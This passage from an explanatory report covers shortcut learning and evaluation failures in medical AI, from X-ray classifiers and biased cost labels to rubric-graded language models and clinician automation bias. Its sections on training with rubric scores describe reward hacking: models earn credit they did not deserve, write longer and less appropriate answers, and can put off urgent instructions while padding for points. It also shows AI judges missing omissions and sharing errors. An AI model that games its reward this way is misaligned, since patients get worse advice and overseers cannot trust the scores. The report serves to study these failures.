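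The Valencia test may have missed some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If either was correlated with COVID-19 in both the training and external test data, a classifier could rely on it and still pass the test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from real signs of the disease.

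As with pneumonia, reading one report at a time would not have revealed the markers' influence. A radiologist might not even have known whether a report was right, because a patient can test positive for COVID-19 without visible signs on an X-ray. But someone who knew how the developers had assembled the images could have suspected a shortcut before seeing any output.

Better data can remove particular shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes tests for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in several COVID-19 collections. The tests found both differences in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. A collection could still pass these tests and contain other shortcuts, such as markers.

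### When the records reward the wrong pattern

A hospital can sometimes expose a shortcut in an X-ray classifier by testing it on images from other hospitals. This is harder when the misleading pattern comes from how doctors treat patients, because other hospitals' records may contain it too.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But another system, which learned readable rules, produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

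The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent patients with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher. A model that used the pattern to send them home would have deprived them of the treatment that kept their death rate low.

The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, though they couldn't see it directly as they could in a rule. They could have corrected for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns they didn't know of, so they chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but they could simply change asthma's weight.

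Their worry was reasonable. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the records of 14,199 patients from the original project, 10.86% of whom had died. The model had an AUC of 0.857 and showed the effect of each feature as a graph. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that the two new patterns were also due to earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) notes that nobody in the 1990s had spotted the chest pain pattern, because the rule-learning system had not produced a rule about it.

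A doctor looking at one patient's score would probably have noticed the problem only in an extreme case. The 2015 model adds up contributions from dozens of features on a log-odds scale and converts the total to a probability. If asthma took 0.2 off the total for a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10%, the predicted risk would be 8.3%, and few doctors would object to either number. A doctor might well object if the system recommended sending home a patient with severe asthma who was struggling to breathe, but that objection would be based on knowledge of asthma rather than on the score.

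Waiting to see what happened to patients would not have helped either, because as long as hospitals kept sending patients with asthma to intensive care, most would survive and the low scores would look accurate. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that a model scores better on the test set when it learns these patterns. Caruana considers such a model good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer may only want to forecast how patients will do under their usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care.

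In another well-known case, the problem was the label the software was trained to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developer had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care. Sicker patients cost more on average, but Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers attribute such gaps to unequal access to care and to how patients and the health system interact.

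The researchers compared scores with health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, 4.8 against 3.8 on average. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

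An ordinary accuracy check would have missed this. The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that conventional validity checks would have accepted cost as a measure. Unlike the X-ray classifiers, this software had learned the task its developer set. A reviewer would reject the correlation between cost and need, which the developer had built into the label.

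Doctors reviewed some of these outputs individually. For patients above the 55th percentile, the software showed primary care doctors information from the patient's records and prompted them to consider enrolment. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, which was not significantly different from the actual figure. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic illness at each level of score would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so doctors weren't responsible for all of this gap. A doctor looking at one patient's score also had little chance of seeing the bias, because it was visible only by comparing Black patients with healthier White patients who had the same score.

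### Equal test scores, different models

A set of rules, a logistic regression and a modern readable model all learned the asthma pattern, because any model that learned it fit the records better. Other shortcuts vary between models, even when a developer trains the models in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. The classifier with a and b is a small example, since every pair that adds up to 1 gets a perfect score.

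They looked for underspecification by training a model several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the starting values of some of the network's numbers. They compared the copies on ordinary test data and on stress tests, whose cases were chosen to reveal differences in what the copies had learned.

For example, the researchers trained 50 copies of a network that recognises objects in photographs. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.1 percentage points, but on heavily pixelated versions the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A larger model trained on far more data averaged 55.5% accuracy on the pixelated images, compared with 19.7% for the first network. Across its 30 copies, the standard deviation was still 0.8 points on pixelated images and only 0.1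 on ordinary photographs, so the extra data and size had not removed the problem.

The same thing happened with a medical model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies trained with different random seeds performed similarly on the standard test but varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training. The difference is probably not due to chance, even though there were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for all four familiar camera types but noticeably different ones for the new type. A clinic that bought a new camera could therefore get good or bad results depending on the random seed used to train its model.

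The evidence was weaker for a model that classifies skin conditions. Accuracy varied more across ten copies of the model on some skin types than it did overall, but small samples could explain most of that variation. The exception was type IV on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin colour, where the researchers found some sign of real differences between copies, though they described the result as exploratory.

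In one experiment, language models had to decide whom a pronoun referred to, for instance whether "she" meant the surgeon or another person in the sentence. The wording always settled the answer, but a model could also use a shortcut and go by how many women work in the occupation. The researchers trained 100 models, which all scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the standard test. But the correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A developer choosing among these models by test score would have had almost no idea how much each one relied on gender.

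Because of underspecification, a retrained model could have the same test score as the old version but use a different shortcut, so a careful audit of the old version might not apply to the new one. DeGrave told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that researchers had published instructions for making their models instead of the models themselves, and that randomness in training meant the same instructions could produce a range of models. The team therefore built and audited hundreds of them.

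When underspecification leaves several models with the same test score, one of them may rely mostly on legitimate reasons, and developers could choose it without losing measured accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues found signs that developers could push training towards such models without lowering the score. But when a shortcut predicts the labels better, as with the surgical ink, avoiding it will lower the score on that data, and developers have to accept that.

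### Do current medical models still learn shortcuts?

Researchers working on medical images in 2026 still treat shortcuts as a current problem, even though most of the models described above are old and today's are far more capable. *Beyond Classification* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, image borders and scanning protocols among the features that medical models may use while scoring well on familiar data. It also raises the possibility that a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, could reach a correct diagnosis while its internal summary of the image had little to do with the diseased area. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) says that shortcut learning is well documented in the behaviour of medical AI models, but that researchers still know little about how it works inside the networks.

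Models that combine images with language can also go wrong because the question itself can give away the answer. If a test asks whether X-rays show a fracture and the answer is usually no, a model could score well by saying no without using the images. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) argues that accuracy on common medical benchmarks overstates how well these models reason about images and hides their reliance on shortcuts in the text.

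Even a model trained on images from thousands of sources may rely on spurious correlations, though it has less reason to depend on the quirks of one hospital. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which covers general rather than medical models, explains that large and varied datasets still contain correlations that hold most of the time, and a model can rely on them too heavily. For example, most cows in a collection of a billion photographs would still be standing on grass.

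The demographic tests of current language models described earlier gave mixed results, so a hospital can't predict from them how the product it uses will behave. A high score on a standard benchmark doesn't help either if most of the benchmark's cases are ambiguous.

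## What do guidelines and rubrics fail to check?

In a separating case, a shortcut changes the output, so a reviewer could notice it, but this depends on whether the criteria cover the part that changed. Often they don't, because nobody foresaw the error or because the change is an omission. The criteria may also accept several answers, and sometimes they include the questionable correlation.

### Errors nobody anticipated

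Someone usually writes a rubric before seeing the answer it will grade. For a question about chest pain, it might award points for advising the patient to call an ambulance. An AI judge then checks the answer against each criterion and adds up the points. If the answer contains a mistake that no criterion covers, the score may not change. In an example from *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026), an answer with a dose a hundred times too high scored about the same as the safe version.

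They planted errors in medical answers to find out how often this happens. OpenAI's o3 model first answered questions from three benchmarks. Two other models decided which of 13 kinds of error, such as a wrong dose or an invented study, could apply to each answer. Another model inserted one error without using the rubric and changed as little else as possible. A program checked the size of the edit, and another model checked that the error was there and could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment. An AI judge then scored the original and altered answers separately against the benchmark's rubric.

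Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, assessed 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of the 234 reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs and disagreed most about invented evidence. In one altered answer about hair transplants, a correct statistic had a made-up citation. A physiotherapist thought this would not change the patient's care, while a doctor thought it could make the patient more likely to consent.

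On every benchmark, the most common result was that the error left the score unchanged:

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

HealthBench Professional, a set of tasks for clinicians, probably did worst partly because its rubrics average only about two criteria per question, compared with more than eleven in HealthBench. Ties were also the most common result on HealthBench when Farrow and colleagues used different models to plant the errors or grade the answers.

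The kind of error mattered a great deal. These are some of the results for HealthBench:

| Planted error | Original scored higher | Same score |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when the patient needs urgent care | 72.8% | 23.6% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% |
| Missed contraindication | 56.7% | 38.7% |
| Omitted step or safeguard | 33.6% | 55.8% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 56.0% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% |
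| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% |
| Wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 15.8% | 71.9% |

Someone writing a rubric can guess that an answer about chest pain should mention urgent care, but can't list every number that an answer might get wrong. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors that every reviewer thought could change a patient's care.

In another experiment, a rubric was worse at telling correct answers from false ones without criteria that check specific facts. Farrow and colleagues took 490 pairs of correct and false answers to medical questions and measured how often a rubric gave the correct answer the higher score, counting a tie as half. On the hardest pairs, a rubric with about 29 detailed criteria per question scored 0.792, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Removing the criteria that checked specific facts lowered the score to 0.662 and raised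 ties from 3.6% to 39%. A generic rubric, with criteria such as "the response must be medically accurate", scored 0.641 with the same judge. A weaker judge using the generic rubric scored 0.397, so it preferred the false answer more often than the correct one. A vague criterion doesn't give the judge a specific fact to check, so the result depends on what the judge already knows.

Even the 0.792 is probably too high an estimate for new clinical questions. The model that wrote the detailed rubrics had seen most of the research abstract that the correct answer came from, and someone writing a rubric for a new question would have no such abstract.

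Adding criteria for known kinds of error helps, but it causes false alarms. With a criterion about invented evidence, the judge detected 90.6% of the planted examples, but it often flagged real studies as invented, especially ones published after its training data ended. The researchers also tried checking each claim against search results, using 380 pairs with equal rubric scores. This flagged about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged something in 55.3% of the original answers, but nobody had verified those answers, so some of these flags may have been right.

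The planted errors were false, missing or overconfident statements that a sufficiently knowledgeable reader could find in the text. None was a shortcut, but the same limit applies to shortcuts, because a score changes only when a criterion covers whatever changed in the answer. If a shortcut led a model to recommend the wrong dose, the results above suggest that a rubric would often miss the error. In an ambiguous case, where the shortcut leads to the right dose, the answer contains no error and would get full marks even when checked against a perfect list of facts.

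### Omissions

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that AI judges are little better than chance at noticing a missing fact. They listed the facts established in each transcript of a medical consultation and corrected a note on the consultation until it covered the list. They then made flawed copies of the notes, removing a fact from 293 copies and adding or altering one in 202.

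The eight judges differed in whether the researchers asked them only about unsupported statements or also about missing ones, whether they answered yes or no or gave a score, and whether they answered once or eight times. When a note had added or altered content, the judges scored it lower than the intact version 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When a note had omissions, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, where chance is 50%.

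A judge in a hospital has no intact version of the note to compare with. When judges scored notes one at a time, the best one flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of intact notes. Judges told to look for missing content and answer yes or no flagged over 40% of notes with omissions, but also about 32% of intact notes.

Fox and colleagues think this happens because an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine. The judge can check an invented allergy against the transcript, but nothing in the note prompts it to look for a missing one. Detection improved when they had the judge first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of intact notes, and another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, so both still missed most omissions. Both versions failed when the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, for instance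 when the examination section omitted a finding but the conclusion still referred to it.

Omissions are also common. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors. A shortcut could easily cause an omission. Suppose a model mentions physiotherapy to patients with back pain only if their record lists an employer. Every sentence in its advice to an unemployed patient could be true, and a judge who checked only those sentences would find nothing wrong.

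### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using several judges and trusting them when they agree seems like an obvious remedy, but it works well only if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much independent evidence a group of judges provides:

effective number of judges = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges count as ten independent judges if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), but as only one if they always make the same errors (ρ = 1).

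Hossain and colleagues tested ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.206, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

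The effective number measures how much evidence the judges' agreement provides, not how accurate their decisions are. The majority vote of the three strong judges was right 93.3% of the time. A group of eleven strong and weak judges had a higher effective number, 3.8, but its majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time. A hospital may still do best with the strongest judges available, as long as it doesn't treat their agreement as three independent opinions.

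Other researchers have found the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge. It lists several possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct answers, but does not establish which mattered. If disagreement among the raters was the cause, some of the judgments counted as shared errors may not have been errors.

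Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Their study did not examine shortcuts, but if a model and its judge had both learned to associate an irrelevant detail with a certain treatment, the judge would probably find a recommendation based on that detail reasonable.

Some direct evidence also comes from medicine. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an evaluation of a system that advises on children's care. When asked for a simple pass or fail, AI judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Panels of different models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge.

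An overall agreement rate can hide such failures. Abou Mrad and colleagues constructed an example in which clinicians consider five of 100 notes unsafe, and two judges each agree with the clinicians on 95 notes. The first judge passes all five unsafe notes, so it would not protect a patient. The second would, because it catches all five, though it also wrongly flags five safe notes.

### Training on the scores

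Developers also use AI judges' scores to choose between versions of a system, which can make the errors that the judges miss more common. Suppose that, with one prompt, 10% of an AI scribe's notes contain a false statement and another 5% omit something important. With a second prompt, these figures are 2% and 20%. A judge that detects only false statements will score the second prompt higher, even though 22% of its notes are faulty, compared with 15% for the first.

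Training a model on the scores repeats this choice thousands of times. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical questions, rewarding it for the rubric points that an AI judge gave it. They then had three stronger judges check the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit. When the training judge was weak, all three rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% by the end. Often the training judge had given credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. With a better training judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

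The better judge solved only part of the problem because the rubric was incomplete. Judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric and the original model's when they didn't. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger trade-off in clinical consultations. Training raised a model's coverage of the desired content by 5 points but reduced the appropriateness of its answers by 28 points, to less than half the original level. The trained model also wrote four times as much as before. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, the model could delay the decisive instruction, such as to call emergency services, and make up the lost points by adding more advice. Both experiments used small models and neither measured harm to patients, so they don't show how large the effect would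 be in a commercial product.

Rewarding a model for rubric points also doesn't discourage shortcuts that lead to acceptable answers because, as with the X-ray labels, the model gets the same reward whichever reason it used.

### Answers too coarse to show a difference

Sometimes a criterion covers the right decision but records it too coarsely. For example, Q-PAIN, a 2021 test, asks a model whether it would prescribe an opioid to a patient in pain, and repeats the question with patients of different races and genders. GPT-3, an early language model, had a 26.6% probability of refusing Black women and 24.8% for White men.

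The opioid study by Roy and colleagues, described earlier, began by repeating part of this test on four newer models. The models correctly agreed to prescribe in almost every case, and GPT-4o-mini's probability of refusing was about three in a million. Because almost every patient got a yes, the yes-or-no answers could no longer be used to detect differences in how the models treated patients.

The length of the prescription still varied. Q-PAIN++, the researchers' extended version of the test, keeps the same cases but changes the answer choices. GPT-4.1-mini chose the expert's answer, a one-week supply, for all 80 patients when the only alternative was four weeks. When the choices also included two weeks and "none of the above", it chose one week for only 67.5%. A reviewer who checked only whether the patient should get an opioid would have passed nearly all of these answers.

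The models' choices seemed to depend partly on which option was in the middle and partly on its actual length. When the researchers changed the middle option from two weeks to three in versions of the cases with extra medical history, the models chose it 7.2 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o-mini's rate barely changed, from 89.7% at two weeks to 87.3% at three.

Adding guideline passages had uneven benefits. With guidelines, GPT-5.4 chose one week 95% of the time when it had two options and 100% when it had four. GPT-4o-mini improved from 20% to 96% with two options but fell to 56% with four. The order of the passages also affected the results. When GPT-5.4 received the same passages in reverse order, the share of patients for whom it correctly agreed to prescribe fell to 86%.

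Demographic differences were small by comparison. After the new options appeared, GPT-4.1-mini moved to a longer supply for 40% of White patients and 30% of Asian, Black and Hispanic patients. With only 20 patients in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. After the researchers added medical history to the cases, they found significant demographic differences only for Llama 3.1, the smallest model, and only when it had no guidelines. Someone auditing these models by varying only the patient's identity would therefore have cleared most of them and missed how much their advice depended on the list of options.

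The study used only ten surgical cases, and one week was the right answer in all of them, so a model with a fixed preference for the shortest supply would have answered every case correctly. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, so they couldn't measure how often a model changes its answer when the identical case is run again. Some of the smaller changes may therefore be random variation.

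Whether a case is ambiguous therefore depends on how much detail the reviewer records about the answer. If a shortcut changes a prescription from one week to two, the case is separating if the reviewer records the length, but ambiguous if the reviewer records only whether the patient got the drug.

### When every permitted answer passes

Even a reviewer who checks the exact length of treatment can miss a shortcut if the guideline permits more than one length. Suppose a guideline allows one or two weeks of a drug after minor surgery. Of 1,000 patients, 300 are healing slowly and would do better with two weeks, and the other 700 would do better with one. The model doesn't use healing speed. It gives two weeks to the 200 patients who needed an interpreter and one week to everyone else, because doctors in its training data tended to do that. Slow healing is equally common among patients who needed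 an interpreter and those who didn't.

| Patients | Number | Better length | Model recommends | Within the guideline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter, healing slowly | 60 | Two weeks | Two weeks | Yes |
| Interpreter, healing normally | 140 | One week | Two weeks | Yes |
| No interpreter, healing slowly | 240 | Two weeks | One week | Yes |
| No interpreter, healing normally | 560 | One week | One week | Yes |

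All 1,000 prescriptions pass, although 380 patients get the less suitable length. The earlier formula for breaches that get through gives 0 however careful the reviewer is, because b is 0.

The 380 patients are separating cases, since a model that considered healing would have recommended something else for them. But every prescription passes whichever reason the model uses, so the reviewer can't learn the reason from the verdicts. The evidence is in the prescription lengths. Someone who listed them next to each patient's need for an interpreter would see that all 200 patients in one group got two weeks and none of the 800 in the other did.

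The guideline could close this gap by requiring two weeks for patients who are healing slowly and one week for everyone else. The 380 prescriptions would then breach the guideline, and a reviewer could catch them one at a time. But adding that rule requires evidence that healing matters. Often a guideline permits a range because nobody knows which option is better, and sometimes both are equally good. If they are equally good, a model that chose based on whether the patient had an interpreter would do no medical harm, though patients might still object to being given an extra week of tablets on that basis.

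It is hard to measure how much of medicine is settled by guidelines. Even a written rule can leave a lot open, since the three urologists often disagreed when they applied the same guidelines to the same consultations. The wording of an instruction can matter just as much to an AI judge. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of three commercial scribes in which changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

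In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how well written criteria predict people's choices outside medicine, such as which papers a conference accepts or which changes a software project adopts. They compared models given only each text's scores on explicit criteria with models that could also learn from the full text. The criteria captured at least 85% of what was predictable in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but 61% to 85% in peer review, creative writing and humour.

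These percentages don't transfer to medicine, where a treatment can also succeed or fail regardless of what experts think of it. But the study does show why it is hard for a reviewer to judge what the criteria leave out. Spangher and colleagues had to screen out irrelevant patterns, such as the time of day a text was posted, because a model can use them to predict people's choices. A model that learns from doctors' past decisions could likewise pick up both their unwritten expertise and their irrelevant habits, and a reviewer can't tell these apart using a guideline that covers neither.

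### When the criteria contain the correlation

The criteria can also require a correlation that a later reviewer would reject. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. CKD-EPI, a widely used American equation from 2009, also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In the data behind the equation, Black participants had better kidney function on average than other participants with the same creatinine level, age and sex. The correlation was real, but the equation used race as a proxy for causes that nobody had measured in the individual patient.

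The multiplier could change a patient's care. In the United States, adults can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. If the equation gave 18 before the race adjustment, a White patient would qualify, but a Black patient with the same age, sex and blood test result would get 18 × 1.159, or about 20.9, and would not qualify.

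If a reviewer in 2015 had checked an AI system's estimate for that Black patient against the equation, 20.9 would have passed and 18 would have looked like an arithmetic error. The check would have penalised a model for ignoring race. The bad correlation here was in the standard that a careful reviewer would have used to catch mistakes, whereas in the cost-prediction software described earlier it was in the label that the developer chose.

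In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation that doesn't use race. The US transplant network later required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old equations had delayed. The trade-off is that the new equation tends to slightly underestimate kidney function in Black patients and slightly overestimate it in others. The task force judged that race was not an acceptable reason for a different result, even though it carried some statistical information.

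The text that language models learn from can still contain old criteria. Roy and colleagues cite 2023 research documenting that language models repeat race-based medicine. If a model and the reviewer's calculator both applied the old multiplier, the two numbers would match and the model's estimate would pass.

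## How often do human reviewers catch biased recommendations?

A human reviewer can notice problems that no written criterion covers, as the clinician in the medication study did with the ramipril tablets. But in experiments, clinicians missed many errors in AI advice, including errors caused by a shortcut. In the closest test of biased recommendations, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73.0% to 61.7% when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model.

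The main experiments used wrong answers that were either planted or a model's own mistakes. They did not measure how often reviewers notice that a model reached an acceptable answer through a shortcut.

### A model trained to rely on age

Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and colleagues published the closest test of this question in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray.

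Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI and six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a biased model made them for the other three. In one example, according to the University of Michigan, the researchers trained a model to recognise old age in X-rays and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia, so patients aged 80 or over got high scores. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. The biased model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

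| What clinicians saw | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may therefore have made no difference, and even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave much of the loss. Yet they showed the model's mistake about as clearly as a heatmap can. Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand what a heatmap means before it can help.

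The 11.3-point fall in accuracy doesn't measure the share of biased predictions that clinicians caught. According to The Hospitalist, accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by all the assessments a clinician made. If the bias distorted only one of the three diagnoses for a patient, its effect on that diagnosis would have been larger than the average. A clinician could also have distrusted the model and still got the diagnosis wrong.

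The experiment could measure harm only where the biased model's predictions were misleading, as in the university's example of a patient who did not have pneumonia. An 85-year-old who did have pneumonia would have been an ambiguous case, and a clinician who agreed with the model would have been marked correct.

Researchers can study acceptable outputs by keeping the recommendation and changing the reasons shown for it. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small test of this kind. In 10 cases, doctors saw an AI's suggested insulin dose with an explanation. Without telling them, the researchers had shuffled how much each factor in the explanation contributed. They measured the effect on dose accuracy and confidence, so a doctor who noticed the false explanation could have scored the same as one who never read it.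 The suggested dose also didn't depend on the false reasons, so this tested how doctors respond to a bad explanation, not whether they can detect a shortcut.

### Wrong advice from other models

Clinicians also do worse when a language model gives them wrong advice, even if they have been trained to use it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

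Three physicians graded the participants' reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The group given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and the group given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. If the flawed advice affected only the three cases that contained it, the loss in those cases would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some of those given flawed advice may never have read it.

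The trial had no group that worked without AI, so the difference combines two effects. Physicians who received a flawed recommendation lost the help that the others got from a correct one, and the flawed one may also have led them away from a diagnosis they would have reached alone. The planted errors were wrong answers, so the trial did not test acceptable advice given for bad reasons.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, included the missing comparison between clinicians' choices with and without AI predictions. They asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, using an AI model's own mistakes instead of a planted bias. On decisions where the model tended to be wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time when shown its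 predictions. With the predictions, they gave more unnecessary treatments and missed more necessary ones. The wrong predictions therefore made their choices worse, although tiredness could account for part of the difference because every clinician did the unaided cases first.

### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors who see many patients eventually notice that an AI system is wrong. Across two experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

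In the first experiment the drug worked equally well for both groups, and in the second it did not work at all. At the end, the physicians rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Drug works | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89.3% | 78.3% |
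| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average rating for the "less sensitive" patients was almost exactly right, but the label inflated the rating for the "highly sensitive" patients. The physicians had also left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated on average, too few to show how often such patients recovered without the drug.

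A shortage of evidence can't explain the second experiment so easily. The average physician left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover, yet rated the drug at 47.2 for that group. People tend to overestimate a treatment when recovery is common, so the AI labels were probably not the only cause of this error.

It may have been reasonable for the physicians to trust the labels. The disease was fictitious, so they had no prior knowledge of it, and nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental or validated. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate bias from sensible deference, but argue that the recoveries should still have changed the physicians' ratings. Their experiments did not compare AI labels with the same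 labels from a human expert, so the results may reflect trust in labels generally as much as trust in AI.

Following a recommendation can remove the evidence against it that a reviewer would need, much as intensive care kept the danger to patients with asthma from showing in the pneumonia records.

### Explanations that make advice more persuasive

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found that plain-language explanations made members of the public follow both correct and incorrect advice more often. The researchers asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. An image classifier was right about 10 and wrong about 2. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heatmap, similar images or an explanation written by a language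 model.

Participants were right 69.7% of the time unaided and 75.8% with AI. The written explanations had the largest effect in both directions:

| What participants saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
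| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

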